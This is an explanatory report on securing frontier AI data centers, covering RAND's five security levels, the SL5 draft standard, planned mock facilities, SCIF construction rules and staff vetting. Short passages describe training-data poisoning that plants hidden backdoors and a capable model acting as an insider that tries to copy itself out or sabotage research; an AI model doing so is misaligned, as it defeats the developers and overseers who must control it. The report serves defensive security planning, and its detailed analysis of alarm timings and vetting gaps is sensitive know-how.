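# Secure data centers for frontier AI: prototypes, shielding and isolation

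## Why frontier models may need specially secured buildings

A secure AI data center is a computing facility designed to protect frontier models, those that match or beat the most capable AI models of their time, from theft and tampering. Large data centers already have guards, locks and encrypted networks. Some developers and security researchers envision facilities that would go much further, using methods governments use to protect intelligence secrets, such as shielded rooms and networks with no link to the outside world.

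The current idea of specially secured buildings for frontier models comes from work by the research organization RAND (2024), which sorted attackers into five classes and concluded that protection against the strongest class was not yet possible. RAND calls such protection Security Level 5 (SL5). Security engineers have since drafted a standard for facilities that might reach it.

### Inside an AI data center

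The main thing to protect is a model's weights, the numbers it learns during training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. Training a frontier model and running it to produce outputs, which is called inference, both take so much arithmetic that ordinary processors are too slow. AI data centers therefore rely on accelerators, chips that specialize in this arithmetic. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs). Each accelerator reads the weights from very fast memory in the same package as it works.

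*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an AI data center is laid out. Several accelerators share a server with general-purpose processors, and the servers sit in racks. Short, fast links join the accelerators inside a rack, and a second high-speed network joins the racks. Operators often wire racks into larger groups, called pods, and then connect the pods across the hall. This wiring is meant to make tens of thousands of chips work as one machine. Around the computing hall are storage systems for training data, a gateway for requests from outside, and a management area from which administrators configure and monitor everything else.

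Guo and Tomlinson report that at this density hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. These failures affect security as well as reliability, because somebody has to go in and replace the broken parts.

The building's power and cooling systems also link it physically to the outside, even if the hall has no internet connection, because power lines and cooling pipes have to cross the walls. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, accounts for a site's electricity in nested layers: the GPUs, the servers around them, all the computing equipment including switches, and the whole facility including lighting and cooling.

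Frontier AI data centers are very large. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, as a $32 billion project on a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, with enough electricity for the population of Seattle. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, a directory entry from late November 2026, estimates that another site has the computing power of about 1,475,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. Four companies use that site, so models from rival developers can end up in the same facility.

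In 2024, RAND estimated that a frontier model's weights took up terabytes of storage and expected them to grow, but a few terabytes fit on a pocket-sized drive. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a trained model. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but RAND judged the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and partly inferable from them.

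RAND considered model weights the most practical thing to defend for two reasons. Though compact, a terabyte of weights is still large enough that a defender has some chance of noticing or slowing a copy as it leaves. Most people who work with a model also never need to read its weights in full. Weights have still leaked. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, and cited models from Meta and Mistral.

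### What an attacker might want

The discussion began with the threat of weight theft. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), head of the group that later drafted the SL5 standard, pointed out that the loss is not only financial. Whoever holds the weights can remove the developer's safety training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model and for what.

Some attackers would rather have the research methods than the weights. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study, that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Stolen weights are useful at once, but a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Methods are also much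 harder to protect, because one may amount to a few lines of code or something a researcher mentions in casual conversation. Securing the building that houses the computers does little to protect them unless the researchers also work and discuss their methods inside it.

Attackers can sabotage training without copying a model. Thiergart used this threat to explain why American models would need heavy protection even if Chinese developers are close behind and publish many of their own weights. She argued that if two rivals are level when AI begins to automate AI research, progress could speed up so sharply that a delay of months, weeks or even days might decide who stays ahead. This is speculative, and Thiergart conceded that nobody knows how long a setback a developer could survive. But states have already attacked data centers. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities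 in the Middle East on March 1, 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Shielded rooms and isolated networks would not have stopped the drones. Guo and Tomlinson warn that an attack on the systems that control power and cooling can also take a site out of service.

An attacker might also corrupt the model without interrupting its training. Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A secure building offers limited protection against this because the poison arrives in data the developer has chosen to bring in. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) require developers to hold all outside data in a separate staging area for screening, but they acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough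 against a sophisticated adversary.

RAND's 2024 study dealt only with the theft of weights, but the scope has since widened. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, the study's lead author, calls for a national program against theft, malicious modification and sabotage. The draft standard covers the same threats, and it protects a model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights, since a rival can use a large collection of outputs to train an imitation.

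A sufficiently capable model might also pose a threat from inside the building, by trying to copy itself out or sabotage the research it is working on. Thiergart and colleagues class such a model as a distinct form of insider threat and expect defenses against spies to provide much of the protection. This is reasonable as far as it goes, since removing a cable, for example, prevents both a spy and a program from using it. But the March 2026 draft contains no measures specific to misaligned AI and leaves them to later revisions. In the 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no specification could hold a superintelligent system indefinitely and that strong containment would only provide time to find something better.

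### RAND's five levels

RAND defined each security level by the attacker it should stop, describing that attacker by headcount, time and money. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adopted these definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 |
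| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million |
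| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years, with state infrastructure | Up to $1 billion |

SL5, the highest level, assumes an attacker with a hundred times the budget of an SL4 attacker. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, whereas the SL5 class covers only the handful that those states care about most. The SL5 standard adopts RAND's description of this attacker almost word for word, including the access that states have built up over decades.

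RAND defines the top level, SL5, more cautiously than the other four. It says a system at any of the first four levels "can likely thwart" its attacker, or at least most of the attacker's efforts, while an SL5 system "could plausibly" be claimed to do so.

RAND asked for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An SL5 developer would keep weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies in production use, supervise anyone who comes near the weights, and match the protection that the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. A company cannot do all of this by changing settings in a rented cloud account, and RAND wrote that SL5 would mean rethinking how data centers are built.

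These levels come from structured expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and security staff at AI companies, and had experts rate how feasible each of 38 routes of attack would be for each class of attacker. Opinions converged on the lower levels but diverged on the higher ones. Some experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Answers varied especially widely on side-channel attacks, which pick up information that equipment unintentionally gives off as radio waves or in some other physical form. The case for a secure building's most expensive features therefore rests on the threats the experts agreed about least. RAND would reply that the public record understates the danger, because many of its interviewees from national security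 said that most such state operations they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, though it isn't unreasonable.

A secured building also doesn't replace other security measures. RAND stressed that the routes of attack are largely independent, so spending on walls doesn't protect against a bribed employee or a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure server.

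RAND's "not possible" assessment now needs a qualification. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (RAND, 2026) proposes SL5 facilities used only to run trained models, not to train them, and states that developers could build them today with proven technologies. The proposal is a design that has not yet been built.

### The SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force began work in March 2025 under Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, the chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit. Its members come from AI labs, chip suppliers, data center operators and government. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the mission is to give labs the option of adopting SL5 within three to six months of deciding they need it. Labs would do the slow preparatory work now.

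The group published version 0.1 of its standard in March 2026 and labeled it a preliminary draft. The standard has no legal force, and each lab decides for itself which models are dangerous or valuable enough to count as "covered models" that need this protection. The acknowledgments name senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that being listed does not mean endorsement.

The SL5 standard is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalog of security controls. The catalog leaves blanks for each organization to fill in, and an overlay fills some of them and adds guidance. For example, one control calls for entry vestibules with interlocking doors at locations the organization chooses. The SL5 overlay specifies every entry and exit point of the hardened areas where protected information may be. Thiergart and colleagues chose this form partly because many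 high-security organizations already use the catalog and can quickly see what SL5 would add.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found in a gap analysis that existing standards work well in the environments they were written for but do not define weights or training runs as critical assets. It also noted that the field has no common vocabulary for events such as the theft of weights or the poisoning of a training run.

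Version 0.1 of the overlay deliberately covers only measures with long lead times, across networks, buildings, chips, staff and suppliers, and leaves most ordinary controls to later revisions. Thiergart presented it in July 2026 at a workshop on AI data center security. The workshop agenda (NIST, 2026) also lists a talk on a companion overlay for the facilities. Being presented at the workshop does not mean an overlay has been adopted. NIST's own draft, by Guo and Tomlinson, covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power, cooling and staff to separate work.

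### Why preparation takes years

Buildings take longer to change than software. Under the standard, the walls, floor and ceiling of hardened areas need to form one continuous barrier, with protection wherever a pipe or cable passes through. The draft also calls for radio shielding to be built into the structure as far as practicable. Adding these features to a hall full of running machines could mean emptying it first.

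Chips take even longer to develop. Thiergart and colleagues write that hardware security features take years to develop and that customers have to argue for them while the manufacturer is still deciding on the architecture. A lab that discovers in an emergency that its accelerators lack some protection cannot get it by the next quarter. Training and vetting the people who would run such a site also takes time.

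The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, reports in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* that US data center operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40 percent between 2022 and 2024. It judges that the data centers they are building are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers.

The standard's main use case is an AI lab that is close to automating its own research. Thiergart and colleagues give a mostly economic reason. A model that can do AI research may speed up the creation of its successors, and at that stage more of its value comes from work inside the company than from serving customers. Rival states would then have the strongest motive to steal it or slow it down.

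Isolation is also easier to consider for a model used mainly by its own developer, because it has much less need to be online. In 2024, RAND assumed that frontier models need to be reachable online, typically by paying customers, and saw this as an obstacle to isolating them.

The task force wants SL5 to be available by 2028 or 2029, and its draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology conceded that, on the default path, labs would probably reach the threshold of automated research before anyone reached SL5. If that is right, the first models the standard is meant for will run in buildings that do not meet it.

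According to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a mentor page from the research training program MATS, Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier labs.

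## Mock data centers and prototype builds

A mock data center is a trial facility where engineers test security measures before they are used to protect a real frontier model. It can hold dummy weights, so hired attackers can try to steal them and engineers can remove whatever fails. The SL5 Task Force appears to be the only group that has announced one for SL5. It has released few details and, as of early December 2026, appears to have published no results.

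### The SL5 Task Force

The task force has grown quickly. In May 2025, Thiergart described a group of about 40 people working quietly across the industry. By March 2026, according to Thiergart and colleagues, its technical track alone had 100 people. A separate executive track of industry security leaders advises on direction. Most of these people presumably have jobs elsewhere, because the core staff is small. *Security Level 5*, a company profile on the job-search site Simplify, lists a staff of ten or fewer and 13 open positions.

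The group began as a project inside the Institute for Security and Technology. It is now called Security Level 5, and Thiergart, who no longer holds her post at the institute, is its chief executive. MATS calls it an "AI Security Tech Lab". According to the Foresight Institute's 2026 profile *Lisa Thiergart*, the work consists of writing standards, creating proofs of concept and advising AI labs.

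In the 2025 talk, Thiergart argued that prototypes are needed even though governments already run highly secure computing sites, because government methods don't fit AI labs well. US security clearances take too long, and many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. Strict compartmentalization, which limits people to the information their own task requires, would reduce productivity too much. Frontier engineers also don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. She proposed reusing government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary, and the new ones have no track record.

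### Preparing now and switching later

The task force calls its aim "optionality". A lab would do the slow preparatory work, including construction, in advance but put off the most disruptive measures until it decided that a model needed them. Those measures include cutting the network's links to the outside world and banning interactive coding on the machines that hold the weights. Delaying them would avoid slowing researchers down for years before the threat justifies it.

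The promised switching time varies by source. Thiergart and colleagues say within six months, the Institute for Security and Technology says three to six months, and the institute's staff profile, *Lisa Thiergart*, gives one to three months. The institute's two figures are undated, so it is hard to tell whether the target was pushed back or the group never settled on one number.

Even one month could be too long if, as Thiergart has argued, a setback of days could prove decisive once AI automates AI research. A lab would therefore have to begin the switch well before its models reached that point, based on a forecast. Switching late also can't protect research methods that a spy has already copied, and any device planted while the site ran under ordinary rules would remain unless an inspection found it.

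Nobody seems to have publicly timed a data center's switch from normal operation to full security rules. A mock data center would be a good place to try, by running the site normally, imposing the rules and counting the days until research works again.

### What the group has disclosed about its prototype

The fullest account is on a page where the task force recruits research fellows through MATS. The group says it will build a prototype SL5 data center "this year" together with frontier AI labs, and that the world will need the technology within one to two years. The page is undated, but it mentions a 2026 fellowship, and Simplify also gives 2026 as the target. Less than a month of 2026 remains, and the group does not appear to have announced that the prototype is finished.

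A physical site seems to exist, because fellows working on physical security would go to "our datacenter" and test its components in person. The group's staff say they are prototyping mock data centers, which could be anything from a few shielded racks in a rented hall to a complete building. The group has not named the labs or said where the facility is. The fellowship takes place in the San Francisco Bay Area, but the data center could be elsewhere. It is safest to describe the project as planned, with some prototyping under way.

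The list of work is broad for such a small team:

- Physical security covers the hands-on component tests and a publication called AI705, whose name suggests an AI version of ICD 705, the US rules for secure intelligence facilities.
- Network isolation pairs the building of an air gap, meaning no connection at all to outside networks, with a benchmark of how productive researchers are behind it.
- Supply chain research looks at how to buy the hardware and software for an SL5 site.
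- Verification work would check that hardware and software are what they claim to be, partly through attestation, in which a chip produces a signed proof of its identity and the code it runs.
- Custom hardware means designing new, simple components where necessary. Simplicity matters because, as Thiergart argued in 2025, every added complication gives attackers another possible way in.
- Red teaming, the practice of hiring people to attack a system in order to find its weaknesses, needs methods and infrastructure suited to SL5.

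The team also plans a new version of the standard, guidance on implementing it, and designs that keep costs down. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists a job at the group that includes red teaming AI training infrastructure, though the job summary is labeled as AI-generated.

The name "Project MoAT" and the only size figure come from Simplify, which says the project tests the standard against the constraints of a real data center of 1 to 2 megawatts. This is weaker evidence than a statement from the group itself, and it does not make clear what MoAT is. Simplify mentions MoAT and AI705 together as examples of "threat modeling, prototyping, and cost-benefit analyses", so MoAT could be the mock facility, a study of an existing data center, or some of both. Simplify also warns that the project depends on frontier labs and facility partners, whose delays would hold up the prototype.

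### What one or two megawatts can show

If the power figure is right, the mock site is tiny compared with current AI data centers. James (2026), in *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, reported in July that the Chinese developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt site and switched on part of it. At full capacity, the Z.ai site would draw 500 to 1,000 times as much power as the mock site.

An Nvidia H100 accelerator needs very roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, so 1 to 2 megawatts would run perhaps 700 to 1,300 of them. Epoch AI estimates that the Colossus 2 site has computing capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100s.

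A thousand chips are more than enough to run a frontier model. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so three terabytes of weights would fit on about 40 of them, and the working data would need more. The task force could load a dummy model of realistic size and test whether limits on outgoing data would stop someone from copying it. A thousand chips are too few to train a frontier model, because a run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take about 25 years.

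A small build is also good for testing things that a large site just has more of, such as doors, shielded racks, and pipes that pass through a wall. Engineers could learn whether a shielded rack overheats, or whether technicians start propping a door open because the entry procedure takes too long. Finding these problems in one room is much cheaper than finding them in a finished building.

Other problems appear only at scale. If 100,000 chips produce one hardware failure an hour, a thousand similar chips would produce one about every four days, and escorting repair crews would be little burden on the staff. Inspectors might examine each of a thousand chips by hand, but this would be impractical for a million. A small site also lacks the long runs of cable that join racks and pods across a large hall.

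Training across several sites is another gap. The draft standard confines each Weight Enclave, the isolated part of the network whose machines can read the weights directly, to one facility. Transfers too large for the enclave's outgoing data limit must travel on encrypted physical media, such as hand-carried drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may make distributed training infeasible, but they speculate that some forms of training might need only one exchange of updates a day. Two small mock sites could test that idea better than one large site.

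### Other builds and proposals

Fluidstack, which builds and operates data centers for AI developers, has given the clearest public sign of related work of any cloud operator. Its chief information security officer, Jason Kichen, appears in the acknowledgments of the SL5 standard. Its July job advertisement, *Physical Security Engineer, R&D* (2026), describes a role designing access control, video, intrusion detection and perimeter systems for the company's reference design, a template for its sites. The engineer would also produce drawings for installers and help test the finished systems. The advertisement mentions neither SL5 nor radio shielding.

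An earlier, more ambitious advertisement from January, Fluidstack's *Senior Data Center Physical Security Engineer* (2026), covers security from the outer perimeter to tamper detection on individual racks. It calls for regular penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, and refers to US Defense Department standards and "the most sophisticated adversaries on the planet". Fluidstack evidently wants to do this work, but a job advertisement doesn't prove that a prototype exists, so this report counts its effort as planned.

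The AI labs have disclosed less that is relevant to a physical prototype. OpenAI's *Data Center Physical Security Systems Engineer* is another job advertisement, for someone to set the security architecture of the company's data centers around the world. The role concerns operating sites rather than a trial facility. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that the company had begun two "moonshot R&D" projects by April 2, 2026, but starting research does not mean that a building is under construction.

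Government projects exist only as proposals. In 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, recommended that the US write guidelines for protecting weights and prototype them in a government facility. This would address one weakness of a private trial, since a government site could draw on cleared staff and classified knowledge of how states attack. Nevo's proposed national program and RAND's design for an inference facility have not been carried out either.

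No public source describes a completed test of a whole facility at SL5.

### What a useful trial would measure

Thiergart and colleagues list open questions that could form part of a mock facility's test plan. They ask how much a shielded rack must weaken signals, whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and how far separate hardened areas can safely share power, cooling and fire suppression. The facility could try the alternatives side by side.

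**Leakage.** Leakage tests should cover a working data center, with the racks running, the cables and pipes in place, and people going in and out, because an empty shielded room is easier to seal. Testers would measure radio, sound and power-line signals outside the walls with the machines off, then during training and inference, and again after months of wear. They would also need to find out whether an outside listener could learn anything from the signals, since a weak signal may reveal more than a strong one. Comparing a rack built to the full US specification for shielded enclosures with a cheaper version would show whether the extra spending reduces leakage.

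**Detection of intruders.** The draft standard takes its alarm response times from the rules for US intelligence facilities. Guards have 5 minutes to respond where secret material is accessible in the room and 15 minutes where it is locked in approved containers. A running rack can't be locked in such a container, so the 5-minute limit seems to apply. That is fast enough only if the barriers keep an intruder from reaching the racks and finishing the attack before the guards arrive. If the sensors take one minute to detect the intruder and the guards take five to arrive, the remaining doors and cabinets have to hold for more than six. A trial could time each step, preferably without warning the guards.

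**Hired attackers.** A failed break-in is weak evidence that a data center is secure. If ten independent attempts all fail, the true chance of success could still be as high as 26 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. Thirty failures lower that limit to about 10 percent. Hired teams will also lack the resources of an SL5 attacker. Testers can partly make up for this by giving the team a head start, such as the building plans, a valid badge or an administrator's account. The head start also lets the team test inner layers of security that it might not otherwise reach. The team should attempt sabotage as well as theft, since attackers who can't copy the weights may still be able to shut down the cooling.

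**Repair times.** Under the draft standard, anyone without the highest of five staff clearance levels needs a continuous escort inside the hardened areas, and at least two authorized people must be present at all times. Both rules also apply to equipment vendors. The average number of servers out of service equals the number that fail per hour multiplied by the hours each repair takes. If one server fails every hour, six-hour repairs keep six servers out of service and two-day repairs keep 48 out. Planners could measure the repair time at a mock site and multiply it by the failure rate of a full-size cluster. Their estimate would be too low if crews at the larger site had to wait for escorts.

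Researchers' output is probably the hardest thing to measure, because research progress is irregular and people differ enormously. A fair test would randomly assign comparable tasks to an isolated network and an ordinary one, have the same people work in both, and last long enough for them to get used to the restrictions. The testers could count completed experiments and measure the time from an idea to a usable result. AI agents should take part as well, since the standard's main use case is automated AI research. Agents don't have to commute to a windowless room, but they may rely heavily on online documentation and software packages that an air gap would cut off.

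Good results from a trial would be easier to believe if an outside evaluator ran it. The draft standard lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify its facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Some findings would have to stay secret because a list of weak points would help attackers, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for redacting parts of its roadmap. Repair times and productivity figures are much less sensitive, and a lab deciding whether to pay for such a building would want to see them.

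## Secure rooms, zones and access

The SL5 draft takes most of its physical rules from the US government, which keeps its most sensitive intelligence in specially built spaces called sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs). A SCIF can be one room or a whole building. The Director of National Intelligence set the policy for them in 2010 with Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021) gives the construction details, including the spacing of the screws.

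Thiergart and colleagues replace "classified information" in the government rules with "SL5-protected information", meaning covered models and secrets. They apply only part of ICD 705, and how much depends on a lab's concerns. A lab concerned only with the theft of weights and encryption keys would need fewer of the rules than one that also wants to prevent sabotage, the theft of research methods, or trouble from its own models. The draft does not list which rules apply in each case.

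A site has Red Zones and Black Zones, terms borrowed from SCIFs. Red Zones are hardened, and every system with network access to protected information must be inside one. A researcher's workstation in a San Francisco office therefore needs the same kind of room as a server rack in a desert data center. Black Zones have no network path to protected information and can be in the same building, so a lobby or loading dock can stay fairly ordinary.

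### From the fence to the wall

Government designers use "security in depth" to mean outer layers of protection that make guards likely to notice an intruder before the intruder reaches the SCIF. A single layer is enough to qualify, and it can be a guarded compound, a building with its own access controls, a ring of alarmed offices, or a fence with controlled gates. Security in depth is required for SCIFs abroad but optional in the US. Most large data centers would probably qualify with the fence and gates they already have, so qualifying is weak evidence of how well they would withstand an SL5 attacker.

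*SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) gives the US Defense Department's design criteria for SCIFs and for similar facilities that house secret programs. It calls for a layout in which people pass through less secure areas to reach more secure ones. In large facilities, the most secure area goes in the center, on an upper floor or in the basement. Nobody should have to cross it to reach a less secure area, even when escaping a fire, and general building equipment stays outside it. That last rule is hard to follow in a data hall, where power and cooling equipment often has to be close to the racks.

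The standard SCIF wall is an office partition with extra plasterboard. It has three layers, each five-eighths of an inch thick, on ordinary studs with sound-absorbing filling. Where secret material is stored in the open and the site has no outer layers of security, builders add steel mesh or half-inch plywood. A vault needs eight inches of reinforced concrete or a lining of quarter-inch steel plate.

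Builders run the walls from the structural floor to the structural ceiling, past any raised floor or suspended ceiling. Data centers often run cables and cool air through those hidden spaces, and an intruder could easily use them to get around a wall that stopped short. The structural floor and ceiling have to resist entry just as well as the walls. The wall is also supposed to show signs of tampering, so DoD advises designers to keep the space around it clear enough for inspections.

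In its rules for sites abroad, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center relies on the mesh and plywood walls to resist forced entry for five minutes. Guards may not have all of that time to respond, because the sensors are normally inside the SCIF and an intruder may not set off an alarm until he has cut through the wall. An outer layer with its own alarm would give guards more warning.

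Red Zones also need sound insulation, in one of two grades. With Sound Group 3, someone outside can faintly hear loud speech but can't understand it. With Sound Group 4, even a radio at full volume is faint or inaudible. According to DoD, the insulation stops people from accidentally overhearing a conversation and is not meant to stop deliberate interception, so Thiergart and colleagues overstate its effect when they write that it prevents eavesdropping. It is worth having around the offices where researchers talk, but a lab that expects a foreign intelligence service to listen would need more protection.

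Builders have to seal both sides of every hole that a pipe, duct or cable makes in the barrier. A duct opening larger than 96 square inches also needs steel bars, a grille or something similar to keep people out, unless its height or width is less than six inches. Inspectors need a hatch to check the bars.

These rules will be harder to apply to an AI data center than to an office. DoD warns that sound baffles in the ducts can significantly affect ventilation design, and an AI hall produces far more heat than an office. Electrical lines should enter a SCIF at a single point, yet DoD advises having two separate utility services on different routes for critical operations. A lab could bring both lines in at the same point, but then a fire there could cut both.

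### Doors, alarms and guards

A SCIF has one main entrance, with a combination lock and electronic access control. Emergency exits have no handle on the outside, and their alarms stay on 24 hours a day. Staff leave their phones in lockers by the door. The government criteria recommend an entrance vestibule, mainly to block the view and muffle sound.

The SL5 draft requires vestibules, whose interlocking doors and added sensors are meant to stop one person from following another in. The draft does not explain how a rack would get through. A lab would need a vestibule large enough for freight, or a separate entrance that guards open under special procedures. SCIF rules allow steel roll-up doors if they have alarms and bolts on both sides.

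Thiergart and colleagues ban wireless devices, microphones and cameras from Red Zones. As written, the ban seems to cover security cameras as well as webcams. DoD also keeps cameras out of SCIFs. Keeping cameras out makes sense in a room full of secret documents, but data center operators commonly use them to watch their racks. Without cameras, a Red Zone depends more on door records, tamper sensors and the people in the room.

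Door switches and interior motion sensors protect a SCIF when it is empty. The alarm system must be independent of the fire alarm and other building systems. A failed sensor sets off an alarm that continues until somebody investigates, and more than one false alarm in 30 days triggers a technical review. If the whole system fails, cleared staff must occupy the room or guards must watch its perimeter until the system works again.

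This system suits an office that empties at night, but motion sensors are much less useful in a hall where technicians work around the clock. DoD doesn't normally require the sensors above false ceilings or under raised floors at US sites, but a data center would have good reason to add them there.

The draft leaves out an exception to the government's alarm response times. ICD 705 extends the five-minute limit for material in the open to 15 minutes if the site has security in depth. Without that extension, a lab would need guards at its data hall within five minutes even if the hall were behind several fences. The stricter limit is safer, but it isn't clear whether Thiergart and colleagues meant to tighten the rule.

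### Alarmed conduits for encrypted traffic

Unencrypted data leaving a SCIF has to travel through a protected distribution system, which is a hardened conduit or a cable route with alarms. The SL5 draft requires the same protection for all traffic that leaves a Red Zone from an isolated Weight Enclave, even if it is encrypted.

The extra protection is reasonable at SL5 because the attacker might know of a flaw in the encryption equipment, or might record traffic now and hope to decrypt it later. But a conduit is practical only over short distances. The draft's summary describes conduits as a measure for "nearby connections", while its detailed rule makes no exception for long distances. The draft therefore leaves unclear what a researcher in San Francisco would need to receive a model's output from a Weight Enclave several hundred miles away.

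### Who approves a SCIF and who builds it

To build a SCIF, a company needs a government sponsor, probably through a contract, according to *An overview of what’s required for the construction of a SCIF*, a guide from the security contractor Adamo Security. For a military SCIF, the approving authority must also certify that there is a clear operational need and that no existing SCIF can meet it. A lab that only wants to protect its own model would not normally qualify, because it has no classified intelligence to store.

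Once a project has a sponsor, a government accrediting official follows it from concept to completion. A site security manager writes a construction security plan, which the official must approve before anyone awards a construction contract. The manager inspects the work and has three business days to report any departure from the plan. Accreditation comes after site inspections and a review of the paperwork, which includes a detailed security checklist and an assessment of radio leakage. A project needs a waiver to exceed a standard as well as to fall short of it, so a lab that built to SL5's stricter rules inside a real SCIF might need one for the extra security.

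The government guards construction because a spy who hides a device in an unfinished wall may never need to break in. In the US, American companies build SCIFs using US citizens and permanent residents, unless the official approves other safeguards. The site may have identity checks and random searches. In countries with a high technical threat, trained observers watch uncleared workers, and only Americans with Top Secret clearances may close up and finish the walls.

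The SL5 draft relies on ICD 705 for construction rules and adds none of its own. Applying the government's rules to a large data center would mean vetting and monitoring a much larger construction crew than an office suite needs. It would also be harder to conceal the building's purpose. DoD tells designers not to identify a SCIF on planning documents and suggests labels such as "Restricted Area", but Epoch AI already publishes chip and power estimates for individual AI data centers.

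### Staff levels and the two-person rule

The draft uses five sensitivity levels in place of government clearances. Each position gets a level based on its access to covered models and critical infrastructure. The draft outlines the levels, and a separate document defines them in full.

| Level | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 | Background disclosure and baseline checks; periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months | Standard nondisclosure agreement; acknowledgment of monitoring |
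| SenL-2 | Similar monitoring to SenL-1 | Same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper vetting and closer monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Adds interviews with the person and with references | Notice of travel; acknowledgment that some actions need two people |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians of the weights; restrictions after leaving the job |

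Even a SenL-4 employee needs a SenL-5 escort in a Red Zone, and the lab has to log everything the visitor does. The two-person rule applies both to presence in the room and to sensitive operations on the weights, which need approval from two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian. A lab can enforce this with cryptography, for example by splitting a secret key so that neither person's half works alone.

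SenL-5, the level for weight custodians, is a poor fit for people who repair machines. A technician who replaces fans doesn't need to control the weights, but would need SenL-5 to work unescorted. A lab would have to give its highest level of trust to many repair workers or employ many escorts. A separate level that allowed physical access without authority over the weights might be better.

Escorts also have a harder job in a data hall than in an office. In a SCIF's most restricted rooms, staff lock away any material a visitor isn't authorized to see. Running racks can't be put away, so the escort has to watch what the visitor touches and understand the work well enough to recognize tampering.

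The two-person rule protects better against one spy than against two. Suppose a lab has 100 SenL-5 staff and two of them work for the same foreign service. They are one of 4,950 possible pairs. If the lab assigned 20 pairs a day at random, the two spies would work together about once every eight months. If staff could choose their own shifts, the spies could work together whenever they liked. Random assignment therefore only slows the attack, because an SL5 attacker can wait for years.

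### Can a company vet and certify itself?

Vetting begins with a form that Thiergart and colleagues call a "Private SF-86", modeled on the disclosure form for US security clearances. A company can check the answers against sources it can legally access, and at the two highest levels it interviews the person and their references. It can't search intelligence files, but the government does, even for some builders. Officials must check CIA records and the files of the host country's agencies before non-US citizens work on certain SCIFs abroad.

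Those files matter because a foreign service can recruit someone with clean finances, a real degree and sincere references, and the only evidence against that person may be in an intelligence database. Government vetting fails too (Edward Snowden had a clearance), but private vetting starts with less information. Privacy laws may also restrict monitoring in California, where much of the AI industry is based, and in Illinois. The draft leaves open how to screen non-US citizens to an equivalent standard.

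Thiergart and colleagues describe their system as the strongest feasible private approximation of clearances, and ask whether labs will also need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Nevo likewise includes personnel security in his proposed national program. Private vetting alone is probably not enough for SL5, but it would be much stronger than an ordinary corporate background check, and labs could use it for foreign staff who can't get US clearances. The government might be able to close part of the gap by checking names against its files and telling the lab only whether it had a concern.

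Self-certification can also remove the separation between writing the plan and approving it. On a government project, the site security manager writes the plan and the accrediting official approves it. The SL5 draft lets a company's site security manager do both, so the person who wrote the plan and oversaw the work could also approve the result, while colleagues were pressing to open the hall.

A company certifying itself would also lack some information that government officials use. The government's threat ratings for foreign countries are secret, and so are weaknesses in radio protection when linked to a particular location. Even the main standard for installing SCIF alarms, UL 2050, is available only to organizations that can show they work in national industrial security.

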